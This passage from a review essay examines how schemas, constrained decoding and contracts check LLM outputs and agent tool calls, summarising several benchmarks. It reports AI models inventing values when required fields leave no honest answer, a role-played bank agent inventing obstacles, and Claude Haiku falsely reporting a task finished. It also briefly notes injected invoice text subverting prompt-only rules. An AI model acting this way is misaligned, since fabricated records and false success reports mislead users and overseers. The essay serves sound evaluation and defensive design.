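Exact matching also understates the models' accuracy. It rejects "United States" where the reference answer is "American", and correct lists in a different order. GPT-5.4 scores 88.7 per cent instead of 82.5 when answers get credit for shared words. Some reference answers are also wrong, and Singh and colleagues estimate from samples that about 3 per cent of the text records contained errors. The rate of wrong values that would harm a user is therefore probably below 17 per cent for the best models, but the benchmark can't show how far below.

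Other errors are clear. One model gave the target age as 25 to 35 when the product discussed in the meeting was for people aged 15 to 35. Long transcripts were by far the hardest source. The best model got 23.7 per cent of their values right, compared with 67.2 per cent for the scanned documents.

These runs only put the schema in the prompt, so they don't show what constrained decoding would change. In a smaller test, Singh and colleagues had the providers enforce the schema for three models on the 115 transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Flash's schema compliance rose from 86.0 to 95.6 per cent, and its share of correct values from 23.7 to 27.0 per cent. For GPT-5.4, compliance fell from 86.9 to 80.8 per cent and correct values from 18.0 to 17.3 per cent. The paper doesn't explain why enforcement left so many invalid records. The test's limit of 2,048 tokens per reply may have cut some of them short,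 which is one of the exceptions in OpenAI's guide.

Singh and colleagues have a stake in the ranking because it includes Interfaze-Beta, a model from their own company. This is a reason to be cautious about which model leads, but less of a reason to doubt the gap between valid form and correct values, which Interfaze-Beta also shows.

### Three hundred restaurant orders

The benchmark by Singh and colleagues scores a harmless difference in wording the same as a wrong fact. Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, instead tests whether a program could safely act on the record. Li's benchmark, OrderBench, has 300 orders for a restaurant with a seven-item menu. The orders fall into ten equal groups, including simple orders, orders that leave out an ingredient, orders that conflict with an allergy, and orders for things the restaurant does not sell. The model returns a status (accepted, needs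 clarification or rejected for safety), the items, the customer's allergies and diet, a question for the customer if necessary, and its reasons.

A program compares the record with an answer derived from Li's hand-written rules. Semantic success requires the right status and an exact match on the items and the customer's constraints. An unsafe acceptance is an accepted order that conflicts with an allergy or diet or includes something unavailable. Four models each processed all 300 orders twice, once with the schema only in the prompt and once with the provider enforcing it, for a total of 2,400 calls.

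| Model | Schema | Schema-valid (%) | Semantic success (%) | Unsafe acceptances (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | in the prompt | 100.0 | 83.0 | 0.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | enforced | 100.0 | 81.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | in the prompt | 100.0 | 31.3 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | enforced | 100.0 | 30.7 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | in the prompt | 68.7 | 31.7 | 13.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | enforced | 100.0 | 36.0 | 8.3 |
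| Gemma-2-2B | in the prompt | 91.7 | 0.0 | 45.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | enforced | 100.0 | 2.0 | 41.7 |

With enforcement, every record from every model was schema-valid, but semantic success changed by no more than 4.3 points. Enforcement significantly reduced unsafe acceptances for the two smallest models. Gemma still accepted more than two in five of the 300 orders when it should have stopped or queried them, and each of those acceptances was schema-valid.

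GPT-OSS-120B's failures are milder than its score of 81.3 per cent suggests. With the schema enforced, it chose the right status for 296 of the 300 orders and accepted nothing unsafe. It did worst on the 30 orders that conflicted with a diet, getting only 11 fully right, though none of the other 19 would have reached the kitchen. At most four of those 19 can have had the wrong status, so at least 15 must have failed on something else, such as how the record described the diet.

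OrderBench shows that when every output fits the schema, the share of correct orders can still be anywhere from 2 per cent to over 80. It is a small synthetic study by one author, with one prompt, one provider and open models, two of which are small and date from 2024. Its percentages don't predict how often a real restaurant's agent would err, and a better prompt or a stronger model could improve them.

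### Checks for five wrong orders

Li prints five wrong orders that were schema-valid, four from Qwen3-30B and one from Gemma-2-2B. Most of them break rules that a programmer could write in a few lines. A contract for the handoff to the kitchen might be:

```
send an accepted order to the kitchen
    require   for every item i in the order:
      menu       i.dish is on the menu, and the menu allows
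                 every addition to it and removal from it
      allergy    allergens(i) ∩ allergies(customer) = ∅
      diet       diets(customer) ⊆ diets(i)
```

A ∩ B is the set of elements that A and B share, ∅ is the empty set, and A ⊆ B means that every element of A is also in B. The program computes `allergens(i)` and `diets(i)` for the dish as ordered, including anything added and excluding anything removed. Otherwise it would approve fries with cheese sauce because plain fries contain no dairy.

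| What the customer asked for | What the model accepted | Condition that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| A classic burger with pineapple | The burger, with pineapple as an addition | Menu: the burger's list of additions has no pineapple |
| No dairy, and cheese sauce on the fries | Fries with cheese sauce | Allergy: dairy is in both sets |
| Satay noodles, from a customer allergic to peanuts | Satay noodles | Allergy: peanuts are in both sets |
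| A vegan option, a classic burger with extra cheese | The burger with extra cheese | Diet: the burger's diets don't include vegan |
| Two vegan bowls, only one with avocado | Two bowls, both with avocado | None |

Checking the menu condition requires only the record and a copy of the menu. The schema could even include the condition by listing the permitted additions for each dish, and constrained decoding would then prevent the model from writing "pineapple". But if the status comes before the items, the model may already have written "accepted" when it reaches the additions. It could then only choose another topping or none, and the customer would get a burger without pineapple and no explanation. For this rule, checking the finished record is safer than constrained decoding because the check can send the order back for clarification.

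The allergy and diet conditions depend on where the program gets its information about the customer. OrderBench's record has a field for this information, but the same model fills it in. If the model leaves out "dairy", `allergies(customer)` is empty and the fries pass. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn about this kind of self-attestation, and Li found errors in carrying over allergies in 4.7 per cent of all cases with the schema enforced. A restaurant could instead take the allergies from the customer's account or ask about them in a separate form. Searching the customer's message for words such as "peanut" would be a useful backup, although a search for "dairy" would miss someone who writes that they are lactose intolerant.

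The two bowls pass all three conditions, and no further rule about the record and the menu would catch the error. Qwen3-30B wrote one line for two vegan bowls with avocado, which is the right record for a customer who says "Two vegan bowls with avocado." As in the sorting example, checking only the output can't distinguish this customer from the one who wanted a single bowl with avocado.

With the sentence available, the missing postcondition is easy to state:

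```
    ensure    bowls in the record = bowls in the sentence
    ensure    bowls with avocado in the record
              = bowls with avocado in the sentence
```

The sentence gives 2 and 1, and the record gives 2 and 2, so the last condition fails. OrderBench can make this comparison because Li's rules supply the numbers for the sentence. A restaurant has to extract them from what the customer typed, which is the task the model just got wrong. With the schema enforced, GPT-OSS-120B got 70 per cent of the orders in this group right, Qwen3-30B got 7 per cent, and the two smaller models got none.

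Li recommends that an agent validate each record against the catalogue and the safety policy and, if validation fails, fail closed by asking the customer. That would have stopped four of the five orders, provided the allergies and diets were correct. The fifth would have passed because neither the catalogue nor the policy contains the customer's sentence. A second model could read the sentence and count the bowls, though it might misread "only one" in the same way. A fixed rule could ask for confirmation whenever a message contains "only one" and the record has a single line, but it would miss "avocado on mine but not on hers". The simplest reliable check is probably to read the order back to the customer before sending it ("two vegan bowls, both with avocado"), so that they can correct it.

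## Required fields that make a model invent an answer

The invoice schema described earlier requires a due date, but some invoices don't print one. A model reading such an invoice can satisfy the schema only by writing a date the supplier never gave. In most of the tests so far, the input contained the right answer. When it doesn't, a schema can rule out every honest answer as well as let wrong ones through.

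Developers can easily write such a schema by accident. OpenAI's Structured Outputs accepts only schemas that make every field required, according to company documentation quoted in the developer forum thread *API rejects valid JSON schema*, so a developer who wants an optional field has to allow null as one of its values. In another thread, *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a user describes telling GPT-5.2 to leave an invoice record at its default values if it could not extract anything. Given empty input, the model returned a record full of invented values. The user could not reproduce this through the API, so it is only an anecdote, but a larger experiment found the same behaviour.

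### One question in three formats

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, asked thirteen models about things that their input did not contain. In the main test, the input was a social media post with its engagement figures, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. The model had to describe how people had reacted. The post and the question stayed the same while the format of the answer changed:

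- **Prose:** two to four sentences, in which the model could say that it had no replies to go on.
- **JSON with an escape value:** an escape value is an allowed value by which a step can report that it has no answer. Here it was `insufficient_evidence` in fields with a fixed list of values (called enums) and null in the others.
- **JSON with required fields:** a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative reaction, with no escape value.

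Since the input has no replies, any specific sentiment, theme or reaction is invented. A program can therefore score the JSON answers by checking whether the fields contain concrete values or escape values. This works because Usman removed the evidence beforehand. On real posts, the same check could not distinguish an invented "mixed" from a correct one. The prose answers needed a second LLM as a judge, so those figures are less certain.

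The table gives the percentage of answers with invented content. Each figure comes from 40 trials, except for Opus in the two JSON formats, which had 53.

| Model | Prose | JSON with escape value | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
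| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Seven other open-weight models | 82–100 | 98–100 | 100 |

The effect was clearest in GPT-5.5. It invented a reaction every time when the fields were required, once in 40 trials when it answered in prose, and never when it had the escape value. With required fields, for example, it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had not seen.

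With required fields, ten of the thirteen models invented a reaction in 100 per cent of their answers. But nine of the ten were open-weight models that had already done so in 65 to 100 per cent of their prose answers, so the format could add little. Usman's claim that the form itself causes the inventions is convincing for GPT-5.5 and plausible for Gemma 4 e4B, but most of the other models would have invented an answer anyway.

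Haiku and Opus mostly refused the required format. Haiku replied in prose in all 40 trials, explaining why it could not fill in the fields honestly. Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials and invented values in 7. Sonnet invented values in 90 per cent of trials. Size does not explain the difference, because Sonnet is larger than Haiku and smaller than Opus. Usman attributes the difference to training, though the experiment cannot show how the models' training differed.

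These models could refuse because the schema was only in the prompt. Constrained decoding would have prevented a prose reply, and Usman did not test GPT-5.5 or the Claude models with it. OpenAI's separate refusal field is meant for safety refusals, not for missing evidence.

### A contract that no honest result can satisfy

When a post has replies, the contract accepts some of the results its designer intends it to accept. But if there are no replies, the only correct result is that there is no evidence. A schema with required fields rejects that result, so every result it accepts is wrong.

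Usman suspects that providers train models to treat a schema as a hard rule and admitting ignorance as a softer preference, so models follow the schema when the two conflict. A smaller test, with only ten trials per model, fits this explanation. An instruction not to infer sentiment had cut invented answers in prose from 39 to 4 per cent in an earlier version of the task, but with required fields it made no difference to four of six models, including GPT-5.5. It did work for Phi-4, which went from inventing every answer to returning null in every field, although the schema did not allow null.

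The type of field also matters. Usman's second set of inputs consisted of 20 customer support tickets that gave details such as the priority and the number of earlier contacts, but stated that nobody had transcribed the customer's call. With required fields, GPT-5.5 invented something on every ticket:

| Required field | Type | Invented by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's sentiment | enum | 20 of 20 |
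| Main complaints | array | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quote | free text | 0 of 20 |

The model labeled customers "frustrated", apparently because the priority was high and they had called before. The enum had no escape value. In the quote field, the model wrote "no quote available", an unplanned escape value that the schema allowed because the field accepted any text. Usman recommends checking each schema before use with a program that flags every required enum without an escape value. Unplanned escape values are also risky, because a program that prints the quote field will present "no quote available" as the customer's words.

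When the ticket included a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every required field correctly on all 20 tickets, so the missing evidence caused the inventions and refusals. None of the Claude models invented anything on the tickets without a transcript, not even Sonnet. Sonnet may be more careful about inventing what one customer said than about summarising what many people said. Usman points out that the ticket schema also asked for a verbatim quote, which made the invention more obvious. Either way, an invention rate measured on one kind of record doesn't carry over to another.

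*PhantomFill* has one author and uses synthetic inputs in English and two kinds of record. It also has few trials per cell, so even with no inventions in 40 trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval reaches 9 per cent. GPT-5.5's change from 0 to 100 per cent is far too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences in the table may be.

### What an escape value fixes

An escape value puts the honest result back into A, but invented answers are still schema-valid, so the outcome depends on which the model writes. GPT-5.5 used the escape value in every trial and Opus in 91 per cent. Of the nine open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B used it in 40 per cent of trials and the other eight rarely or never, although the paper's abstract states that all nine ignored it.

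Constrained decoding did not help. Usman ran five open-weight models with an engine that enforced the schema and allowed the escape values. In 200 trials (the paper's text gives 203, but its table adds up to 200), no model used an escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction. They used one 12 times for the level of controversy, which did not count towards the score. Usman concludes that the models recognize the option and use it only where they don't have to give up an answer. But 9 of the 12 uses came from Qwen 2.5 7B and 3 from Llama 3.1 8B, and the other three models never used an escape value. The simpler explanation is that the schema allowed both "positive" and "insufficient_evidence", so if a model gave "positive" the higher probability, constrained decoding did not change that.

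Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, found a related effect in three small Qwen3 models that had to choose one of ten tools, or "None" if no tool suited the request. Lee tested them in English and Korean on 200 requests, each with and without a suitable tool. In four of the six combinations of model and language, constrained decoding made the models significantly worse at declining than when they wrote freely, by 29.5 percentage points in the worst case, even though the grammar always allowed "None". It also made them better at picking the right tool when there was one. Constrained decoding therefore made the models more likely to name a tool, whether or not one suited the request.

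Asking the model to declare a failure before it answers seems to work better. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) made Gemini 2.5 Flash call a tool, such as one that looks up a bank balance, that returned something unusable. The model invented a value or gave a false reason for withholding it in 14.1 per cent of 688 replies. This never happened when the tool reported an error, but it happened in 45.3 per cent of replies when the tool reported success and returned "[REDACTED]" in place of the value.

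Sethi and colleagues then told the model to begin each reply with a line giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED, and the rate fell to 0.9 per cent. Telling it to verify the tool's result, without naming a failure state, reduced the rate only to 6.5 per cent. The status line may have worked so well because it makes the model decide whether retrieval succeeded, whereas a model can ignore an escape value in a list. But the status-line instruction also listed what counts as a failure, including empty results and redacted values, which may explain part of the improvement. Sethi and colleagues tested the status line on only one model, so it might not help the small models that ignored Usman's escape values.

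Sometimes a program can make the decision instead. The step that summarises reactions could have this contract:

```
summarise the reactions to a post
    require   the input contains the text of at least one reply
```

If the precondition fails, the program writes `insufficient_evidence` without calling the model. This would have prevented every invented answer in Usman's main test. It would not help with a full transcript in which the customer never shows how they feel, because a program can count replies but can't easily tell whether a text answers a question. For such inputs, the contract still needs an escape value, and the model has to use it.

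### What a refusal costs

Haiku's refusals were honest, but a program that expects JSON would treat them as malformed replies. Many programs respond to a malformed reply by asking again, and this can turn an honest refusal into an invented record. Opus invented values in 7 of 53 trials. If a program rejects everything else and allows five attempts, and if the attempts are independent, the probability that it ends up with an invented record is

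1 − (46/53)⁵ ≈ 0.51.

On the support tickets, Opus refused in a more useful way. It returned valid JSON of its own design, with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason, which Usman calls a structured refusal. It doesn't match the required schema, so a validator would still reject it, but a developer can write a schema that allows for it:

```
either   { status: "answered", sentiment, themes, reaction }
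or       { status: "insufficient_evidence", reason }
```

If a model can return a refusal in place of the whole record, a program can tell a lack of evidence from a crash and pass the case to a person instead of trying again. This also prevents a contradiction that Usman saw under constrained decoding, where a record gave a positive sentiment, three themes and an invented reaction, then reported insufficient evidence about the controversy. When an invoice lacks only a due date, it is better for the model to return null in that field than to refuse the whole record.

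### Rules that leave no honest reply

Like a schema, a set of rules can rule out an honest answer if the rules are reasonable separately but impossible to follow together. In *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) had GPT-4o play a bank employee who had to help customers with their bills, while a separate program blocked the step that would show the billing data. A second LLM played an increasingly frustrated customer. Over a series of levels, the researchers took away the agent's ways of answering honestly.

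At the first five levels, they counted no inventions in 420 turns. In the first four, the agent often got out of the conflict by breaking another rule. It revealed data from its prompt 62 times and dropped its role 26 times. At the sixth level, they removed the data and told the agent that the system would detect any break from its role. The agent then told a customer that a "hand-off" to the billing module was taking longer than expected, although its prompt described only a screen that was still loading. The agent invented obstacles in six of the eight 60-turn sessions they ran at this level and a stricter one.

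One comparison suggests that the lack of an honest reply mattered. The researchers tried five roles in the bank, and at the level where the data disappeared, the agent invented obstacles in four of them. The exception was the compliance officer, who could use "I am not authorised to comment" as an escape value without leaving the role.

The evidence has weaknesses. Each level's prompt added to the previous one, so when the honest replies were removed, the prompt also contained permission to give plausible explanations and hints at the behaviour under study. These had produced no inventions at the earlier levels, but they may have contributed once the honest replies were gone. The count of zero is also doubtful, because the paper describes the agent citing invented "audit restrictions" at the fifth level. The experiments used one model, and the code is not public. Rodríguez and colleagues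 suggest, but have not tested, having a program check whether an agent's rules can all be satisfied before the agent replies, and hand the conversation to a person if they can't.

### Abstention as a valid result

In *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, Song (2026) adapts Meyer's design by contract so that an agent can satisfy a postcondition by giving a correct answer, by abstaining and naming the missing evidence, or by escalating the decision to a person. The contract also distinguishes four lookup results: the program found a value, it searched successfully and found nothing, the search failed, or the value is out of date.

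A small program shows why the next step needs to distinguish a missing value from a real zero. It has to allocate 600 kilowatts of demand between two data centres. The second has 400 available, and the record for the first is missing. A common programming shortcut replaces the missing number with 0, so the program reports a shortage of 200 kilowatts that may not exist. Song's version returns `insufficient_evidence` and names the data centre with the missing record. If the record exists and its value is 0, both versions correctly report the shortage. The test did not use a model, but an agent's escape value would be lost in the same way if the next program turned null into 0.

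A step that is allowed to abstain can avoid inventing anything by always answering "insufficient evidence". Song therefore separately counts avoidable abstentions, in which the agent declined or escalated despite having the evidence and authority to act. A release fails if it has too many. Song has not tried the method on a named model.

Measuring avoidable abstentions requires inputs that contain the answer. Usman had such inputs but published no rate of unnecessary abstentions. In the test by Sethi and colleagues, every tool result was unusable, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have got a perfect score. Lee's paired requests avoid this problem because a model that always answered "None" would be right only on requests without a suitable tool.

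## Typed tools in the Model Context Protocol

When an agent calls a tool with a wrong value, the call can move money or delete a file before anyone reads that value. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Its maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when they released the current revision in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In MCP, a program called a server offers tools, and the client, the program that runs the model, calls them on the model's behalf.

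### How a server declares a tool

The bank in the bill-paying example could declare its payment tool like this (real declarations are in JSON):

```
name           pay_supplier
description    Pays a supplier from the company's account. Amounts
               are in euros, not cents. Look up the order first.
inputSchema    order_id     string
               account_id   string
               amount       number above 0
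outputSchema   payment_id   string
               status       "paid" or "pending"
               balance      number
```

The rules for declaring a tool are in the *Tools* chapter of the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The input schema describes the tool's arguments, and an optional output schema describes its result. The server puts data that follow the output schema in a field called `structuredContent`, added in the June 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025). An `isError` flag marks a failed call.

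According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), tool schemas may now use any keyword from the 2020 version of JSON Schema. The schema for a lookup tool can therefore specify that the tool returns either a record or a reason for not returning one, like the structured refusal described earlier.

### One call from start to finish

The client fetches the list of tools and shows the declarations to the model. The model proposes a call by writing a tool's name and its arguments, and the client sends this to the server. The server runs the tool and returns a result, which the client gives to the model for the next step or for its report to the user. A program or a person could check something at six points:

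| Point in the call | What can be checked | Position in the specification |
|---|---|---|
| The model proposes a call | The tool's name and the types of the arguments | Left to the model's provider |
| The client is about to send it | Whether the user approves of the call and its arguments | Advised for sensitive operations |
| The server receives it | The arguments and the caller's access rights | Required |
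| The server returns a result | Whether structured data match the output schema | Required if the tool has one |
| The client receives the result | The same match again | Advised |
| The model uses the result | Whether its next call or its report agrees with the result | No rule |

"Required" here means an obligation on whoever writes the server. The client can't see whether the server validated anything, so a client that skips the advised check on results relies on the server's developer to have done it. For compatibility with older clients, a server should also return its structured data as text, but the output schema applies only to the structured version. If a client validates the structured data and then gives the model the text, the model receives content that the client hasn't checked.

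Servers report an unknown tool or a malformed request as a protocol error, which a model can seldom fix. They report an out-of-range value or a broken business rule as an ordinary result with `isError` set to true and a message, for example that a departure date must be in the future. The client should pass that message to the model so that it can correct the call. In the specification's example of such a failure, the `resultType` field still contains "complete". As with OpenAI's refusals, a program that reads only that field will mistake the failure for a finished result.

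The flag marks only failures that the server detects, so it would not mark the "[REDACTED]" values in the test by Sethi and colleagues, which arrived as successful results.

### What stays in the description

Two rules for the payment tool appear only in its description: amounts are in euros, and the agent must look up the order first. Both rules are requests to the model, the lowest level of assurance. Similarly, the output schema of the specification's own weather tool requires the temperature to be a number, but only a free-text description gives the unit as Celsius. A server that returned Fahrenheit would pass validation, much as the Mars Climate Orbiter's thruster file had the right format but the wrong unit.

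A server can also label a tool as read-only or destructive, but under the specification, clients must not trust these labels unless they trust the server. In a blog post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) point out that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete files. They distinguish hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which enforce one. When a label is useful only if it is true, they want the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime to provide the guarantee instead.

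The rule about looking up the order is a precondition on earlier calls, and a declaration has no field for it. The server cannot rely on the connection's history either, because the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) forbids servers to infer state from earlier requests. Any state that must last between calls therefore needs an explicit identifier, called a handle, which the client sends each time.

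A developer can use a handle to enforce the rule. For example, the lookup tool can return a long random code for the order, and the payment tool can accept only codes that the lookup tool has issued. A model that skips the lookup has no valid code to send. However, the model still has to copy the code from one call to the other, and if it has looked up two orders, it can send the wrong code. Both codes exist and belong to the same company, so the server's access check passes either way.

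Since July 2026, a server can also respond to a call with a question for the user, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this to have users confirm a new project's cost or a query that would delete data.

### Strict tool use

Model providers can enforce the first row of the table through a strict mode, which applies constrained decoding to tool calls. According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, when a developer sets `strict: true` in a tool's declaration, the arguments always match the tool's schema. In the page's example, a booking tool needs a whole number of passengers, and without strict mode Claude might send "two" or "2" as text. Strict mode also guarantees that the tool name in each call matches one of the tools provided.

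OpenAI has a strict mode for function calls, with the same restrictions as its Structured Outputs feature, including the rule that every field is required. Anthropic also restricts the schema language in its strict mode, and it rejects any request that turns the mode on for its computer-use or browser tools.

Anthropic's claim to developers that strict mode removes the need to validate and retry calls is reasonable for types, but an MCP server still has to validate calls because it can't determine which model or setting produced them. The schema languages of MCP and strict mode also differ, so a server's schema may use a keyword that the provider's strict mode does not support. The client then has to drop the keyword or do without strict mode, and the server may be the only program that checks that constraint.

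Anthropic's *Define tools* describes combining strict mode with a setting that forces the model to call one of its tools. This guarantees a well-typed call even when no tool suits the request, just as a required field without an escape value forces the model to supply a value even when none fits. Lee's models could choose "None", but a model forced to call a tool can decline only if the developer adds a tool for that, such as a `no_suitable_tool` that takes a reason.

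### Wrong calls with the right types

For the payment tool, typing excludes a call to a tool that does not exist, a call without an account, and an amount of "twelve fifty". All of the following would pass:

| Error | Example | What a check would need |
|---|---|---|
| An existing but wrong identifier | The account of a supplier with a similar name | The supplier named in the order |
| The right call at the wrong time | Paying an invoice that a colleague paid this morning | The bank's ledger, just before the transfer |
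| A stale or false result | Yesterday's balance, returned as a number | The time of the reading, or a second source |
| A report that misstates the result | "The invoice is paid", when the status was "pending" | The report and the result together |

The bank's server could catch the first two if it has access to the order and the ledger, and the obligation to validate inputs gives its developer a reason to add those checks. For the third, a developer can make the time of the reading a required field in the output schema and have the client reject old readings, though a balance can be false even when its time is correct. The fourth arises after the server has finished, so only the client could catch it, by comparing the report with the result.

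### Reports that contradict the tool

In *ToolHACE*, Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) tested how well models detect the fourth kind of error. They started from ToolACE, a collection of 11,300 dialogues about tool use, and kept those in which a model calls a tool and can answer from the result. To create a contradiction, they changed the tool's result but not the answer. In one procedure, an LLM rewrote one to three values. In another, a program replaced values with ones from other results with the same schema, so the types stayed correct.

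In one example, a tool that converts CMYK print colours to RGB screen colours returned 184, 147 and 115, and the answer repeated those numbers. The result was then altered to 95, 72 and 54, so the answer no longer matched it. A schema that requires three whole numbers from 0 to 255 accepts both results, so the mismatch can only be found by comparing the answer with the altered result.

ToolHACE also includes answers that add unsupported facts, omit something the user needed, or offer an action that no available tool can perform. Some of these errors occurred naturally in answers from four small open-weight models. The test set has 11,606 examples, of which 1,196 contradict the tool's result. A detector reads the tool's result and the answer, and must recognise the error and mark the wrong words. The scores below are for contradictions and use F1, which combines the share of a detector's flags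 that are correct with the share of errors it finds. A perfect score is 100.

| Detector | Recognising the error | Marking the wrong words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 55.2 | 51.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompted | 54.7 | 52.8 |
| Kimi 2.6, prompted | 55.8 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on ToolHACE | 92.8 | 71.8 |

The small trained model did far better than the large general ones, but it was trained on examples made by the same procedures as the test. Models trained on errors from other settings reached at most 74.5 at recognising contradictions. Part of the trained model's lead may come from recognising traces of the editing. Ivanov and colleagues found and removed two such traces in their data. The last sentence began "Would you like" in 99 per cent of the answers that offered an impossible action, and answer length indicated two of the other types of error.

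A plain program could do part of this check by confirming that every number in the answer appears in the tool's result. It would catch an answer of 184 when the tool returned 95, but it would miss "the invoice is paid" when the status was "pending".

Neither kind of detector can check whether the tool was right, because ToolHACE counts an answer as correct if it agrees with the tool. In the original colour example, the tool returned 147 for green and 115 for blue. A common formula gives red as 255 × (1 − cyan) × (1 − black), and green and blue in the same way from magenta and yellow. For the inks in the example (20 per cent cyan, 40 magenta, 60 yellow and 10 black), it gives red 184, green 138 and blue 92. Conversions for a particular printer give other numbers, so the tool's result may not be an error, but the schema and the comparison would pass it either way.

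### Checking what the agent changed

A user who asks an agent to delete a file cares about the file more than the message. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, ignore the message and check the state of the world. They built copies of four office services, including the file store Box and Google Calendar, and wrote 224 tasks for them. Their program records the database before and after each run and lists what the agent added, deleted and modified. A run passes if

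all expected changes occurred, and no other change occurred,

apart from fields such as timestamps that the task tells the program to ignore. The second condition excludes an agent that gets the right file deleted by emptying the whole folder.

One task concerns two copies of a text about Argentina's economic crisis of 2001. The agent has to delete the copy in the wrong folder, read the other one and, if it mentions Argentina, add a tag. As a contract, this might be:

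```
ensure    deleted files = { the copy in the root folder }
ensure    the copy in the history folder has the tag "Latin_America"
ensure    nothing else has changed
```

A typed deletion tool would accept the identifier of either copy, since both files exist. The comparison of states shows which one is gone.

Checking the database also exposes false claims of success. Pysklo and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to organise files in a "hub", a Box feature that developers' programs could not use until July 2025. Without documentation, the model tried an older feature called collections, got empty replies and reported that it had finished. The run was marked as failed because the database contained no hub. With the documentation, the same model created the hub and passed.

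How often this happens is less clear. An LLM judge labelled the errors in 3,955 runs by nine models, and in about half of those runs the models had no documentation. The judge found parameter errors in 43.3 per cent of runs, but this category combines invented parameters with misused real ones. It found hallucinations in 36.8 per cent, which include false outcomes and invented states, actions and capabilities. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was also one of the nine models. The agents wrote their own code to call the services, so typed tools would probably have blocked some of the parameter errors. Documentation alone reduced the share of runs with hallucinations by 21.2 percentage points.

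This kind of check needs access to the state and a list of the expected changes. Pysklo and colleagues had both because they wrote the tasks and built the copies. A company could query its bank's ledger after a payment, but it would have to get the expected amount from a source other than the agent's own record.

Some failures also don't show up in the final state. An agent that makes the right changes but describes them wrongly still passes Agent-Diff. In the Argentina task, an agent could add the tag without opening the file and still pass if the file does mention Argentina. The final state would be the one the contract requires, and only the record of the agent's calls would show that it never read the text.

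## How 40 open-source agents check their model calls

An agent's source code shows which checks its developers wrote, but not which ones they forgot. To find missing checks, Weng and colleagues worked out what each model call should guarantee and compared that with the code. They studied 40 popular open-source agents, including the coding agents Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. Together, the agents have 13.4 million lines of code and 496 call sites, which are places where a program builds a request, sends it to a model and acts on the reply.

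### What a call's contract contains

Weng and colleagues divide the contract of a model call into three phases: preconditions, prompt constraints and postconditions. Prompt constraints shape the request itself, for example through instructions, a schema or a length limit. A typical postcondition is that the model names only tools from the list it received.

Each constraint also has an assurance level, which depends on what could break it. Suppose the bill-paying agent may pay only suppliers in the company's register:

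| Assurance level | How the agent holds to the rule | What could still break it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | The prompt tells the model to pay only registered suppliers | A model error, or text in an invoice that tells the model otherwise |
| Code-checked | A program looks up the account in the register and rejects any other | A bug in the check |
| Capability-bound | The payment tool has no way to send money to any other account | Nothing, unless the agent has another way to pay |

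### Deriving the contract without the code

Weng and colleagues wanted a standard that did not come from the code, because an analyst who reads the code first tends to inherit its omissions. They divided the work among four LLM agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and limited what each could see:

1. The specification agent reads the code around a call and describes the call's job: its inputs, what it must achieve, what uses the result, and which variations are legitimate. Every statement must stay true if the developers replace the current prompt, schema, parser and fallbacks.
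2. The derivation agent reads only this description and writes the expected contract.
3. The extraction agent reads only the code and lists the constraints it imposes, citing the lines.
4. The comparison agent reads the description and both contracts, and gives a verdict on each expected constraint.

The derivation agent may include a constraint only if it can describe a failure that the constraint would prevent. The constraint must also accept every legitimate result and must not already follow from the other constraints. These conditions are meant to keep the contract small, and a typical job ended up with four expected constraints.

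A constraint counts as satisfied only if the code enforces it in the right phase, at the required assurance level and on every path through the program. Otherwise, the comparison agent labels the gap partial if the code covers only some values or paths, misplaced if it checks too late or too weakly, missing if nothing in the code corresponds to the constraint, or conflicting if the code permits what the constraint forbids.

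Three of the paper's authors reviewed the agents' work. Two judged each item separately, and the third settled their 604 disagreements. They corrected wrong items and added missing ones. For the two largest tasks, tracing where replies went and extracting constraints from the code, they reviewed a sample. The final data contain 2,699 expected constraints and 5,017 that the code or its prompts impose.

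### Where the replies go

One reply can contain several results, such as a choice of tool and a report for another agent, so the 496 calls produce 917 outputs. Of these, 48 per cent reach control flow or execution, meaning they can decide what the program does next or the program runs them as code. This figure measures what an output can reach, not how often it changes a run. 73 per cent of these outputs go only to programs or other models, so no user sees them before they take effect.

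Many of these outputs are also hard to check. An output that picks one of five tools has only five possible values, but 40 per cent of the outputs that reach control flow or execution are free text. Programs run 66 of these free-text outputs as code. In six of the agents, outputs also pass from one model call to the next. In STORM, which writes encyclopedia-style articles, these chains have up to 12 steps, so text that an attacker plants early could influence a decision several calls later.

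Developers protect calls whose output can reach control flow or execution about as well as other calls, such as those that only write a summary for a user. In the first group, 20.5 per cent of the constraints are prompt-only and 6.7 per cent are capability-bound, compared with 22.1 and 9.8 per cent in the second.

### Many checks and few complete contracts

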